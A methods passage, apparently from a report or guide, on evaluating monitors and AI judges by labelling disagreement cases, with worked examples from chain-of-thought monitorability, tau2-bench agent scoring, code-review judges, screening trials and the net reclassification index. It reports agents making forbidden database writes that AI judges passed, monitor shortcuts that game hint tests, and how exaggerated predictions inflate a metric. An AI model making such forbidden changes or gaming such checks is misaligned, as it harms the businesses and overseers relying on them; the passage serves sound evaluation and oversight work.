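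Specificity has two parts, one for responses to the question without the hint and one for responses where the model saw the hint but gave a different answer. If these are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is:

g-mean² = 0.75 × √(0.95 × 0.90) = 0.69

The two parts matter when a monitor raises false alarms in only one of the situations. *Value Leakage* (2026) used the measure to study whether models' reasoning disclosed a bias in their answers. Both parts were at or near 1 for every model, so differences between the models' scores came mostly from adjusted recall.

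Even when the score is high, the reasoning may not have produced the answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) warn in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* of a "false sense of monitorability" if a model mentions the hint in its reasoning but takes its answer more directly from the prompt.

Hint tests have their own shortcut, which is to flag every response whose answer matches the hint. In the example above, this rule would have an adjusted recall of 1 and make no false alarms when the model saw the hint but answered differently. When the model saw no hint, the rule would wrongly flag the 20% of responses that matched by chance, for a g-mean² of √0.8, or 0.89. Xiong and colleagues discourage this shortcut by telling their monitor to flag a response only if its reasoning explicitly mentions the hint. Evaluators can check whether such an instruction works by counting how many hinted answers the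 monitor still flags when the reasoning never mentions the hint.

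## Choosing which cases people label

All of these scores need a reference standard, which people usually have to supply case by case. A monitor may read 100,000 transcripts in the time it takes experts to check 1,100. If the experts choose those 1,100 at random and the monitor disagrees with its baseline on 1.5% of transcripts, only about 16 of the ones they check will be disagreement cases. Evaluators can instead label mostly disagreement cases and still estimate overall performance, as long as they also label some cases where the tool and the baseline agree.

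### A sample from every cell

The evaluator runs the tool and the baseline on every transcript and sorts the transcripts into the four cells of the two-by-two table of verdicts. People then label a random sample from each cell. Each label counts for as many transcripts as it represents, which is the size of the cell divided by the number of labels in it:

estimated bad cases = sum over the cells of (cell size / labels in the cell) × bad cases found

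Suppose the 100,000 transcripts and 1,100 labels work out like this:

| Flagged by | Transcripts | Labelled | Found bad | Weight of each label | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 900 | 300 | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Baseline alone | 600 | 200 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Both | 500 | 100 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Neither | 98,000 | 500 | 1 | 196 | 196 |

The tool catches an estimated 180 + 300 = 480 bad transcripts and the baseline 60 + 300 = 360, a ratio of 1.33. The estimated total number of bad transcripts is 736, so recall is about 65% for the tool and 49% for the baseline.

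Without the weights, 13% of transcripts would appear bad instead of 0.7%. The tool's recall would appear to be 85%, because it flagged 120 of the 141 bad transcripts that people found.

The estimate is valid because people label a random sample of the cases in each cell, so it holds even if the verdicts that define the cells are inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence, a method that works even if the confidence is badly calibrated. Uninformative groups only make the estimate less precise.

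### The cell where both are silent

The recall figures depend heavily on one transcript. The single bad case among the 500 labels in the last cell represents 196 bad transcripts, more than a quarter of the estimated total. The 95% interval for a rate of 1 in 500 runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, so the tool and the baseline may both have missed between 5 and 1,087 bad transcripts. From this uncertainty alone, the tool's recall could be anywhere from 29.5% to 88%.

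Even if none of the 500 transcripts had been bad, the cell could still contain about 720 bad ones. Labelling 5,000 transcripts there and finding 10 bad ones would narrow the range for recall to 53–76%.

The ratio of the two tools' recalls is much more certain than either recall alone, because both have the same denominator, the total number of bad transcripts, which cancels out. With these labels, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.2 to 1.5. Labels on flagged cases are therefore enough to rank the tools, but estimating absolute recall also requires labels on cases that neither flagged.

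A company can choose between the tools without labels from the silent cell, even when misses and false alarms are not equally bad. Replacing the baseline with the tool would catch 120 more bad transcripts and add 180 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Keeping the baseline and adding the tool would catch 180 more and add 720 false alarms, so a miss would have to be more than 4 times as bad. The company does need labels from the silent cell to state how much misconduct escapes both checks.

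### Dividing up the labels

The best way to divide the labels depends on what is being estimated. A standard rule called Neyman allocation gives each cell labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of bad cases in the cell. To estimate the total number of bad transcripts in the example, the rule would put about 930 of the 1,100 labels in the silent cell. To estimate how many more bad transcripts the tool catches than the baseline, it would put all of them in the two disagreement cells. The table uses a compromise between these two allocations.

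The rule also needs a guess at each cell's share of bad cases before anyone has labelled it. If the guess is close to zero, the cell gets hardly any labels, and a wrong guess may go unnoticed. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, faced this problem when estimating how much private grant money to US universities was for research. A simple classifier and three language models processed 121,070 grant descriptions, and three people read a sample of 651. In simulated reviews, choosing texts by predicted error gave intervals that contained the true total too rarely, unless every text had a minimum chance of selection. When the predictions were uncalibrated, choosing by predicted error did worse than choosing by grant amount.

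Koomullil drew the 651 texts from strata defined by the four machine readers' votes, and this stratification alone provided most of the available gain in precision. Adding a trained predictor narrowed the interval by only 3%, although the same predictor cut the variance sevenfold with a simple random sample. For an evaluator who already has both tools' verdicts, grouping cases by those verdicts before sampling may be nearly as good as a more elaborate method.

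However, more labels cannot fix an unclear definition. Koomullil's estimate varied by $3.93 billion depending on which of the three people's readings served as the reference. That difference is 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval.

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used software to generate an Amazon dataset of 12,726 product listings, each with a label indicating whether the text supported a claim about the product. They compared these labels with the majority vote of 21 AI judges. An expert reviewed all 1,416 disagreements and found the generated label wrong in 946. Evaluators who assumed that every label matching the majority vote was correct would calculate an accuracy of 92.6% for the generated labels.

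The researchers then checked a sample of 400 agreement cases, 100 where the judges had been unanimous and 300 where they had not. They found 12 errors, all in the non-unanimous cases. Since unanimous cases made up 41% of all agreement cases, the weighted error rate was 2.4% rather than the raw 3%. Even this low rate implies about 270 further errors across 11,310 cases, which reduces the estimated accuracy to 90.5%.

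Scarinci and colleagues put the accuracy of the final labels at 97.9% after the expert's corrections, with an interval from 96.7% to 99.0%. This interval is too narrow because they took the error rate in unanimous cases to be exactly zero. Finding no errors in 100 cases is compatible with a rate of up to 3.6%, which would lower the overall accuracy by another 1.3 percentage points.

### Verifying only the flagged cases

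Some medical studies skip the silent cell altogether. The reference standard for cancer is often a biopsy, which is hard to justify for someone whom every screening test has cleared. Researchers therefore give everyone both tests but verify the result only for people who test positive on at least one. If a is the number of true cases that both tests flag, b the number that only the new test flags and c the number that only the old test flags, then:

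recall ratio = (a + b) / (a + c)

The formula does not include the cases that both tests missed. The same reasoning gives the ratio of false alarms, which is 920 / 740 = 1.24 in the transcript example.

McNemar's test also works here, applied to the true cases that only one of the two tests found. If people label only a sample, the raw counts can be used without adjustment when both disagreement cells are sampled at the same rate. In the example, both are sampled at one in three, and the statistic is (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20, far more than chance would explain.

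Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, point out that the design gives no unbiased estimate of either test's own true positive rate (recall) or false positive rate. When bad cases are rare, this is a serious problem for recall but hardly matters for the false positive rate. In the example, the tool flags about 0.9% of harmless transcripts whether the silent cell holds 5 bad ones or 1,087.

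Treating every unverified case as harmless can overstate a tool's recall. In the example, it would give the tool a recall of 480 / 540, or 89%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains how this problem arises in screening trials, where people who test positive are more likely to get the reference test. The more verification depends on the results of the tests being judged, the more of their misses it leaves out.

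Studies of AI in breast cancer screening often have this structure. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a scan went to a consensus meeting if a radiologist or the AI software flagged it, and it counted as negative if nobody recommended further tests. The study's main measures were cancers detected per woman screened and the share of referrals that turned out to be cancer. Neither measure requires knowing which cancers everyone missed. A recall figure calculated from the same data would be too high because it would leave out those cancers.

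Relative gains are also safe to report. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, AI software picked out scans for another look after two radiologists had read them as usual. This led to 70 more recalls and 24 more cancer diagnoses, an increase of 7%. The share of all cancers found also rose by 7% in relative terms, however many cancers the radiologists and the software both missed. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, describes a Swedish study in which one radiologist with AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. That ratio of 1.04 supports replacing the second radiologist, but it can't be used to work out what share of all cancers either pair found.

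### Labelling the largest disagreements

With many tools to compare, even the disagreement cases may be too numerous to label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, proposed labelling only the cases on which two classifiers differ most, a method they call maximum discrepancy competition. They used it to rank eleven image classifiers:

1. They collected 168,000 unlabelled photos from Flickr and ran every classifier on all of them.
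2. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they measured how far apart the two predicted labels were in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts. Two breeds of dog are close together, while a dog and a fruit are far apart.
3. They kept the 30 photos with the largest distance for each pair, using only photos where both classifiers were at least 80% confident and limiting how many could share a predicted label.
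4. Five graduate students said whether each photo showed either of the two predicted objects, and the majority decided.
5. The researchers combined the results for all the pairs into one ranking.

This took 1,650 labels and would have taken the same number with a million photos. One classifier was right and the other wrong on 53.5% of the selected photos. Both were right on 32.9%, usually because a photo can show more than one object, and both were wrong on 13.6%.

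The ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test. It also separated classifiers with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. VGG16BN and ResNet34, at 73.36% and 73.31%, came ninth and eleventh in the competition, with the larger ResNet101 between them. PNASNet-5-Large fell from third place on ImageNet to seventh in the competition.

That fall could mean that ImageNet accuracy overstated the classifier's ability, or that the classifier does badly on a few extreme photos but well on ordinary disagreements. The competition cannot show which explanation is right, because photos outside the top 30 had no chance of being selected, so no weighting can make the labelled photos represent them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no absolute measure of performance and recommend using it alongside ordinary accuracy.

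*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to language models and compares eight chatbots on four skills. For each pair of chatbots and each skill, the researchers searched 30,000 instructions for the ten that produced the least similar responses, and people chose the better response or declared a tie. This took 280 comparisons per skill. The search needed a penalty for choosing similar instructions, because without it four of the ten writing tasks in one set were about poetry.

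Feng and colleagues also compared their selection with a random one, using seven models on mathematical reasoning. The ranking from their selection matched the order of the models' accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except that the bottom two were swapped. Random selection put the second-best model fifth. This single comparison is encouraging, but another random draw might have done better.

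*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on that point. Luo and colleagues ranked ten reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They used 450 pairs of responses, whereas labelling every pair would have taken 10,000 judgments. Over five runs with different prompts, the rankings varied less than rankings based on the same number of random pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response was better, and it agreed with a majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of the 200 pairs they checked.

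On the contested pairs, where two reward models prefer different responses, the best model agreed with Claude 91.6% of the time and the worst 24.9%. The lower figure is not an estimate of that model's overall accuracy. On each contested pair, exactly one of the two models can agree with Claude, so the average agreement must be 50%. The ten published figures average 49.9%, and they would average about the same if all ten models were excellent.

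### Four evaluators of customer-service agents

Stratified labels can both concentrate on disagreements and support estimates for all cases. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used them to compare ways of scoring AI agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. Im ran 90 tasks with two agent models, four levels of safeguards and three repetitions, for 2,160 episodes. Four evaluators scored each one:

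- Native scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with the benchmark's answer key.
- An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the agent's actions.
- A second version of the judge also receives the company's policy.
- A simple rule checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. An episode passes if the answers match.

The first judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored an episode twice, but it matched native scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed. The judge's consistency rules out random noise as the main cause of these disagreements, but only human labels can show which evaluator was right.

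Im therefore sampled 120 episodes from strata defined by the domain (airline or shop), the level of safeguards and the pattern of disagreement among the evaluators. Each episode had a weight, and the weights added up to 2,160. Im and a colleague labelled the episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy and whether it had made the right decision about changing the database.

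Weighted agreement with the human labels on task correctness was 81.8% for native scoring, 76.6% for the simple rule, 62.2% for the judge with the policy and 58.4% for the judge without it. The judge without the policy wrongly passed an estimated 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%.

The sample contained 11 forbidden writes, in which the agent changed the database although the policy required it to refuse. In one case, the agent cancelled a flight reservation that was not eligible for cancellation, and the conversation ended politely. The original judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. Its input had been shortened, so Im repeated the test on the 120 episodes with full transcripts and added a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

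| | Forbidden writes caught (of 11) | Wrong decisions about changes caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |

These are raw counts from the sample, not estimates for all 2,160 episodes. But the weights seem to have made little difference overall. People judged the task correctly handled in 56.7% of the sampled episodes, and the weighted figure was 56.8%. Im could have sampled more heavily from the episodes where the rule found an unexpected change and the judge passed the agent. That would have found more than 11 forbidden writes, and the weights would have corrected for the extra sampling.

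The rule was certain to get a perfect score on forbidden writes. Im counted an episode as a forbidden write if the agent made an unexpected change and people judged the decision wrong, and the rule flags every unexpected change. The wider group of 53 wrong decisions is a fairer test, and the rule caught fewer than half of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

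The rule also had information from the benchmark's answer key that the judges lacked, namely whether each task called for a change. This is often the hardest part of the decision, so the results do not show that simple rules are better than AI judges at recognising forbidden actions. A fairer comparison would give the judge the same information, but Im did not test that.

Im suggests that companies could supply this information by specifying which types of request should lead to a change. That would work for requests that are always forbidden. But whether a cancellation is allowed can depend on the fare and the timing, so "cancel my reservation" may require a change for one customer and a refusal for another. A company would need software to check those conditions, and any errors in that software would carry over to the rule.

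Giving the judges the policy, which contains the conditions, did not solve the problem. It made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes, up from 5, but it also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failures, up from 11. Sol with the policy would look as good as the rule if it were scored only on the forbidden writes, but its results on the correct episodes suggest that most of its improvement came from a greater tendency to fail everything.

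Some of those 40 verdicts may reflect a stricter standard rather than mistakes. The two annotators initially agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of episodes. They then decided to count an episode as compliant if its final state was compliant, even if the agent had made and corrected an error, and their agreement rose to 74%. A judge that applies the policy literally could still count corrected errors as violations. Labeling every episode compliant would have matched the annotators' labels 68.8% of the time, and no evaluator did better on policy compliance.

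After judging policy compliance a second time, the annotators still disagreed on at least one label in 62 of the 120 episodes, and they settled these disagreements together. When Im dropped the settled labels, native scoring and the simple rule still agreed with people more often than the judge did on task correctness and on decisions about changes. However, the ranking of the evaluators on policy compliance changed.

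## False advantages created by selecting disputed cases

Evaluators often find hard cases by asking several people to rate every case and keeping the ones on which they disagree. If the evaluator then compares a tool with those same people on those cases, the tool will look better than it is. This happens because selecting for disagreement picks out an unusual number of the people's chance mistakes, while the tool's mistakes don't affect which cases are selected.

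Suppose reviewers A, B and C each check 1,000 transcripts for misconduct. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. An evaluator splits the transcripts by whether A and B agree:

| | Transcripts | A right | B right | C right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B disagree | 180 | 90 (50%) | 90 (50%) | 162 (90%) |
| A and B agree | 820 | 810 (99%) | 810 (99%) | 738 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

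Exactly one of A and B is right on each disputed transcript, so their average accuracy on those transcripts is 50% no matter how good they are. All three reviewers are equally good, but C seems far better than A and B on disputed transcripts and clearly worse on the rest. If C were an AI monitor, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it is more accurate than people on hard cases.

Real disputes also include some cases that are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer is right on 70% of 200 hard transcripts and 95% of the other 800, which is still 90% overall. A and B now disagree on 160 transcripts, and C is right on 82% of them. C's accuracy drops from 90% to 82% because these cases are harder, while A's drop from 90% to 50% comes mostly from selecting cases where A and B disagree.

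The comparison between A and B is still fair, because the selection treats them alike. Disagreement cases can therefore be used to compare a tool with its baseline, but not to compare either of them with a third party, because the selection favors anyone whose verdicts played no part in it. Selecting cases by outcome creates a different bias, which favors forecasters who exaggerate.

### AI judges of software

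The same pattern appears in published comparisons between people and LLM judges (language models that rate work in place of people). He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-analysed three sets of human ratings in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. Three people had rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six had rated each of 400 commit messages (notes that explain a change to a program), and nine had rated the readability of each of 124 pieces of code. For each set, the researchers used the judge that had done best in the original study.

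They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and negative for agreement worse than chance. The judge's score was its agreement with the median human rating. To get a matched human baseline, they held out each human rater in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the other raters' scores.

The table gives the results for how adequately a summary covered the code:

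| Human ratings of the summary | Java: summaries | GPT-4-turbo | Held-out human | Python: summaries | GPT-4-turbo | Held-out human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 305 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 183 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Two the same | 266 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 318 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| All different | 23 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 68 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| All summaries | 594 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 569 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

GPT-4-turbo scored well below the human baseline overall but 0.43 above it on the disputed summaries in both languages. However, a summary counted as disputed only if no two people had given it the same score, which almost guarantees low agreement between people. The selection did not restrict GPT-4-turbo's ratings in this way.

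To find out how much of the lead came from the selection, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place:

1. They set aside one of the three human ratings and treated it as the judge's.
2. They called a summary disputed if the other two ratings differed.
3. They compared the set-aside rating with the median of those two, and used the agreement between the two as the human baseline.
4. They repeated this with each rating set aside in turn and averaged the results.

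The human "judge" led the human baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries and against the same two raters. An ordinary person could therefore also appear superhuman in this comparison, and by a larger margin.

### Separate raters for commit messages

In the commit messages example, pooling the ratings creates another unfair advantage. A median of six ratings is steadier than any one of them, so it is easier to agree with. If a study scores the judge against the median but scores people against one another's individual ratings, the judge has the easier task.

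On the 200 messages where people disagreed most about how well the message explained the reason for a change, GPT-4's lead depended heavily on the comparison:

| How the human baseline was obtained | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|
| Individual raters against one another | 0.24 |
| Each rater against the median of the other five | 0.06 |
| Three raters select the messages, the other three supply the baseline and labels | 0.03 |
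| Five raters select the messages and supply the label for both GPT-4 and the sixth | −0.04 |

The second comparison removes most of the advantage from pooling, and the remaining lead is not statistically significant. The third also removes the selection effect by using separate groups of raters. He and colleagues averaged the results over all 20 ways to choose three of the six raters. In the last comparison, the held-out person is slightly ahead, but the 95% interval runs from a human lead of 0.12 to a GPT-4 lead of 0.03.

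GPT-4 kept a small, significant lead of 0.07 when the researchers compared its agreement with individual raters to the raters' agreement with one another. That comparison avoids pooling, but the selection of messages still depends on the same ratings, so the lead doesn't show that GPT-4 is better.

Selection also makes people look too good on the cases where they agree. On the 85 messages that all six people rated identically, human agreement is 1.00 by definition. When the selection ignored the held-out person's ratings, agreement fell to 0.76, though GPT-4 was still significantly worse than the held-out person. In the readability data, by contrast, the same change cut the human lead over the judge, Mistral Large, from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

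### Newer judges

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two methods that combine several AI raters. CodeVisionary has its agents negotiate a score, and SE-Jury combines independent verdicts. Both ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini to limit costs. The table gives each judge's agreement with the median human rating:

| | Python summaries, adequacy: all | Disputed | Commit messages, reason: all | Disputed |
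|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out human | 0.75 | −0.02 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Original best judge | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| SE-Jury | 0.57 | 0.39 | −0.04 | −0.16 |

On the disputed summaries, every judge appears to beat people by a wide margin, as the human "judge" also did. On the disputed commit messages, none of the three newer judges reaches the matched human baseline, but all three exceed 0.40, the raw agreement between individual people. Using that figure as the baseline would have made them look better than human.

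Across all the cases in each set, each newer judge agreed with the median rating more than the original judge did in at most four of nine comparisons. The main exception to the human lead was readability, where CodeVisionary scored 0.52 and SE-Jury 0.46, against 0.40 for a held-out person. CodeVisionary's lead became significant when the judge and the held-out person were compared with exactly the same median. Selecting disputed cases cannot explain this lead, because it was measured over all 124 pieces of code. But the nine raters were students whose agreement with one another was only 0.23, so closeness to their median may be weak evidence about readability.

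He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which gives disputed cases less weight:

score = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H)

For each case, H is the average distance between two human ratings, J is the distance between the judge and the human ratings, and R is the distance between a random scorer and the human ratings. The weight w is R − H, or zero if H is greater than R. A judge that does no better than random gets 0, and one that is as close to the human ratings as they are to one another gets 1.

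This avoids rewarding judges for disputed cases, but it introduces the opposite bias. The human ratings that set the weights also set the human score of 1, so chance agreement between people counts in the human raters' favour. In the example with the three reviewers, if half of the transcripts contain misconduct and A and B provide the human ratings, C would score only 0.78 despite being just as good as A and B. This bias may partly explain why most of the software judges scored below 1.

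### Re-testing only the samples where two tests differ

Medical laboratories have faced a related problem for decades. When a new test is better than the old one, using the old test as the reference standard counts some of the new test's correct results as errors. Laboratories developed discrepant analysis to address this. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) describes the procedure. The laboratory runs both tests on every sample and uses a confirmatory test when they disagree. When they agree, it accepts the shared result without further checks.

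Although this method seems efficient, Hadgu (1996) warned in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that it overstates recall and specificity even if the confirmatory test is perfect. Hadgu was concerned with DNA tests for chlamydia, which researchers had often evaluated this way.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected. The old and new tests each have a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are unrelated:

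| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 64 | 9 |
| New test alone positive | 16 | 81 |
| Old test alone positive | 16 | 81 |
| Both tests negative | 4 | 729 |

A perfect confirmatory test now gives the right label to all 194 people in the middle two rows. The laboratory counts the 9 healthy people in the first row as infected and the 4 infected people in the last row as healthy. The new test's results are then:

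| Reference standard | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 80% | 90% |
| The old test | 43% | 88% |
| Discrepant analysis | 85% | 91% |

Discrepant analysis is much closer to the truth than the old test is, but it favours the new test. Every disagreement initially counts as an error by the new test, and a re-test can only confirm or remove that error. The laboratory never re-tests the samples on which the two tests agree, where a re-test could reveal new errors. Re-testing can therefore raise the new test's score but cannot lower it.

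The problem gets worse if the confirmatory test resembles the new one. If the confirmatory test repeated all of the new test's mistakes, it would settle every disagreement in the new test's favour, and the new test would appear to have 100% recall and specificity.

*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* gives results tables from before and after such a procedure. For another bacterium, *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, the new test and the reference disagreed on 3 of 58 samples. After re-testing, the reported recall rose from 91% to 100% and specificity from 96% to 100%. Relabelling three samples cannot fully explain the revised table, because the number of positives on the new test also rose, from 12 to 14.

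The re-tests are still useful for comparing the two tests. In the example with 1,000 people, each test found 16 real infections that the other missed and raised 81 false alarms that the other didn't, so the re-tests correctly show a tie. The old test would also get 85% and 91% if the laboratory scored it against the corrected labels. When a study reports the corrected figures only for the new test, readers can't see that the tests are tied.

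To estimate the new test's recall and specificity, the laboratory also needs to re-test a random sample of the people on whom the two tests agree, then weight the results.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because it is biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also cites it as an example of how studies introduce bias. When the reference is imperfect, the society's guidance recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" over sensitivity and specificity, because such a study measures only agreement.

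### The net reclassification index

Medical researchers have also tried to turn disagreements between two risk models into a single score. Suppose doctors estimate patients' risk of heart disease from age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and a researcher wants to know whether a new blood marker improves the estimates. In 2008, Michael Pencina and co-authors proposed the net reclassification index, or NRI, which counts only patients whose risk category changes when the model includes the marker:

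NRI = (U₁ − D₁) + (D₀ − U₀)

Among patients who later develop the disease, U₁ is the share whose category moves up and D₁ is the share whose category moves down. U₀ and D₀ are the same shares among patients who stay healthy. A good marker should move the first group up and the second down.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients develop the disease. The marker moves 20 of them to a higher risk category and 5 to a lower one. Of the 900 healthy patients, it moves 45 down and 27 up. The NRI is 15/100 + 18/900 = 0.17, but the net improvement is only 33 patients in 1,000, or 3.3%. Leening, Vedder and colleagues (2014), in *Net reclassification improvement*, reviewed 67 publications in leading clinical journals and found incorrect calculations and common misinterpretations of the index.

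The NRI became popular partly because adding a useful marker to an already good model barely changes AUROC. Doctors also use risk categories to choose treatments, so it seemed natural to count how many patients change category. According to *Reporting standards are needed for evaluations of risk reclassification* (2011), 51 papers used the technique within three years of its introduction.

A later version, the category-free NRI, drops the categories and counts any increase in the predicted risk as a move up and any decrease as a move down. It ignores the size of the change. A model can exploit this by exaggerating, as in this example where the old model is exactly right:

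| | Patients | Old model | New model | Develop the disease | Stay healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 800 | 5% | 1% | 40 | 760 |
| Higher risk | 200 | 30% | 50% | 60 | 140 |

The new model uses no new information and only pushes the predicted risks further apart. Among patients who develop the disease, the predicted risk rises for 60% and falls for 40%. Among those who stay healthy, it falls for 84% and rises for 16%. The category-free NRI is therefore 0.20 + 0.69 = 0.89, which looks like a large improvement. However, the AUROC is unchanged because the patients are ranked in the same order, and the Brier score worsens from 0.080 to 0.089.

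Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, demonstrated this weakness in simulations and real cancer data. In one simulation, the NRI could be improved even though the original model had generated the data, so no better model was possible. They note that researchers who use the AUROC or the Brier score cannot inflate a model's performance in this way, by accident or on purpose.

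### Useless markers with significant results

Predictions can be exaggerated unintentionally. A model fitted to a small sample partly fits random patterns, so its predictions for new patients tend to be too extreme. Pepe, Fang and colleagues (2013), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, showed that such models are likely to have a positive NRI for a useless marker even in a large, independent test set. Testing on new patients shows whether predictions are accurate, but this kind of inaccuracy raises the NRI.

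Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, provide a simple example. They used simulated data on 10,000 people that included a baseline risk score, one useful marker and four markers that were pure noise. They fitted models to 419 people and tested them on the other 9,581:

| Change from the baseline model | Useful marker added | Four useless markers added |
|---|---|---|
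| AUROC | +0.034 | −0.012 |
| Category-free NRI | 0.690 | 0.129 |
| Two-category NRI, threshold at 1% risk | 0.065 | 0.023 |

All these results were statistically significant. The AUROC correctly shows that the noise made predictions worse, while both versions of the NRI show an improvement. The researchers repeated the exercise 100 times with different random samples. For the useless markers, the category-free NRI was significantly positive 62 times and the two-category version 82 times. The change in AUROC was never significantly positive.

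With two categories, the net reclassification improvement (NRI) is the change in recall plus the change in specificity, or twice the change in balanced accuracy. It can weight missed patients and false alarms differently from how a doctor would. If 10% of patients develop the disease, the NRI counts one missed patient as being as bad as nine false alarms. But a doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 1% is willing to treat 99 healthy patients to reach one who needs it.

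Suppose the old model correctly gives 200 people a 3% risk, and the new one wrongly gives them 0.5%. If 6 of them develop the disease, the new model misses 6 cases that the old one caught and spares the other 194 people treatment. If 100 of 1,000 people in total develop the disease, the NRI is −6/100 + 194/900 = +0.16. By the doctor's own standard, though, avoiding 194 unnecessary treatments justifies missing only about 2 cases (194/99), so the change does harm.

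Net benefit uses the doctor's weights and would fall by about 4 patients in this example. It also depends only on patients who cross the treatment threshold, so it keeps the useful part of the NRI, its focus on disagreement cases.

### The defenders' reply

Pencina and several other supporters of the NRI replied to Hilden and Gerds in the same journal. Their main condition is in the title of the reply by Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models*. Making sure first that predicted risks match the observed rates rules out the worst examples, including the model that predicted 1% and 50% for patients with risks of 5% and 30%.

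This condition is reasonable for the version with categories, but it does not fix the category-free version. If the new model had predicted 4.9% and 30.1%, its category-free NRI would still be 0.89, and no calibration check on 1,000 patients could detect such small errors.

In their guide for clinicians, Leening, Vedder and colleagues recommend using risk categories that matter for treatment, reporting the two halves of the NRI separately and checking calibration. They also say that a promising NRI needs a follow-up analysis of decisions or cost-effectiveness. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* takes a similar middle position, recommending a table of patients who change category, with the categories chosen beforehand. It also recommends comparing predicted and observed risks within each cell, to show which model's predictions were closer to the observed risks for the patients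 who changed category.

Critics see little reason to keep the index. Kerr's 2023 paper is titled *Net Reclassification Index Statistics Do Not Help Assess New Risk Models*, and Pepe, Janes and colleagues also recommend avoiding it. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) recommends that studies instead report AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. Ben Van Calster, who co-wrote the 2014 reply, has since recommended net benefit too.

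The critics have the stronger case, since researchers can use net benefit to answer the same question without rewarding exaggeration. Researchers still use the NRI, however. In August 2026, *Improving the reliability of polygenic risk score-based prediction* used it to compare two ways of identifying people with diabetes whose genetic risk predictions were reliable.

### Safeguards

The best protection against selection by chance errors is to use separate raters for selecting and scoring, but this takes more people. For the code summaries, He and colleagues could not do this because they needed at least six raters per case to form two groups of three. Smaller groups also give noisier labels. A team that already has ratings from a large panel can split the panel in every possible way and average the results without collecting more ratings, provided it kept the individual ratings and not just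 the median.

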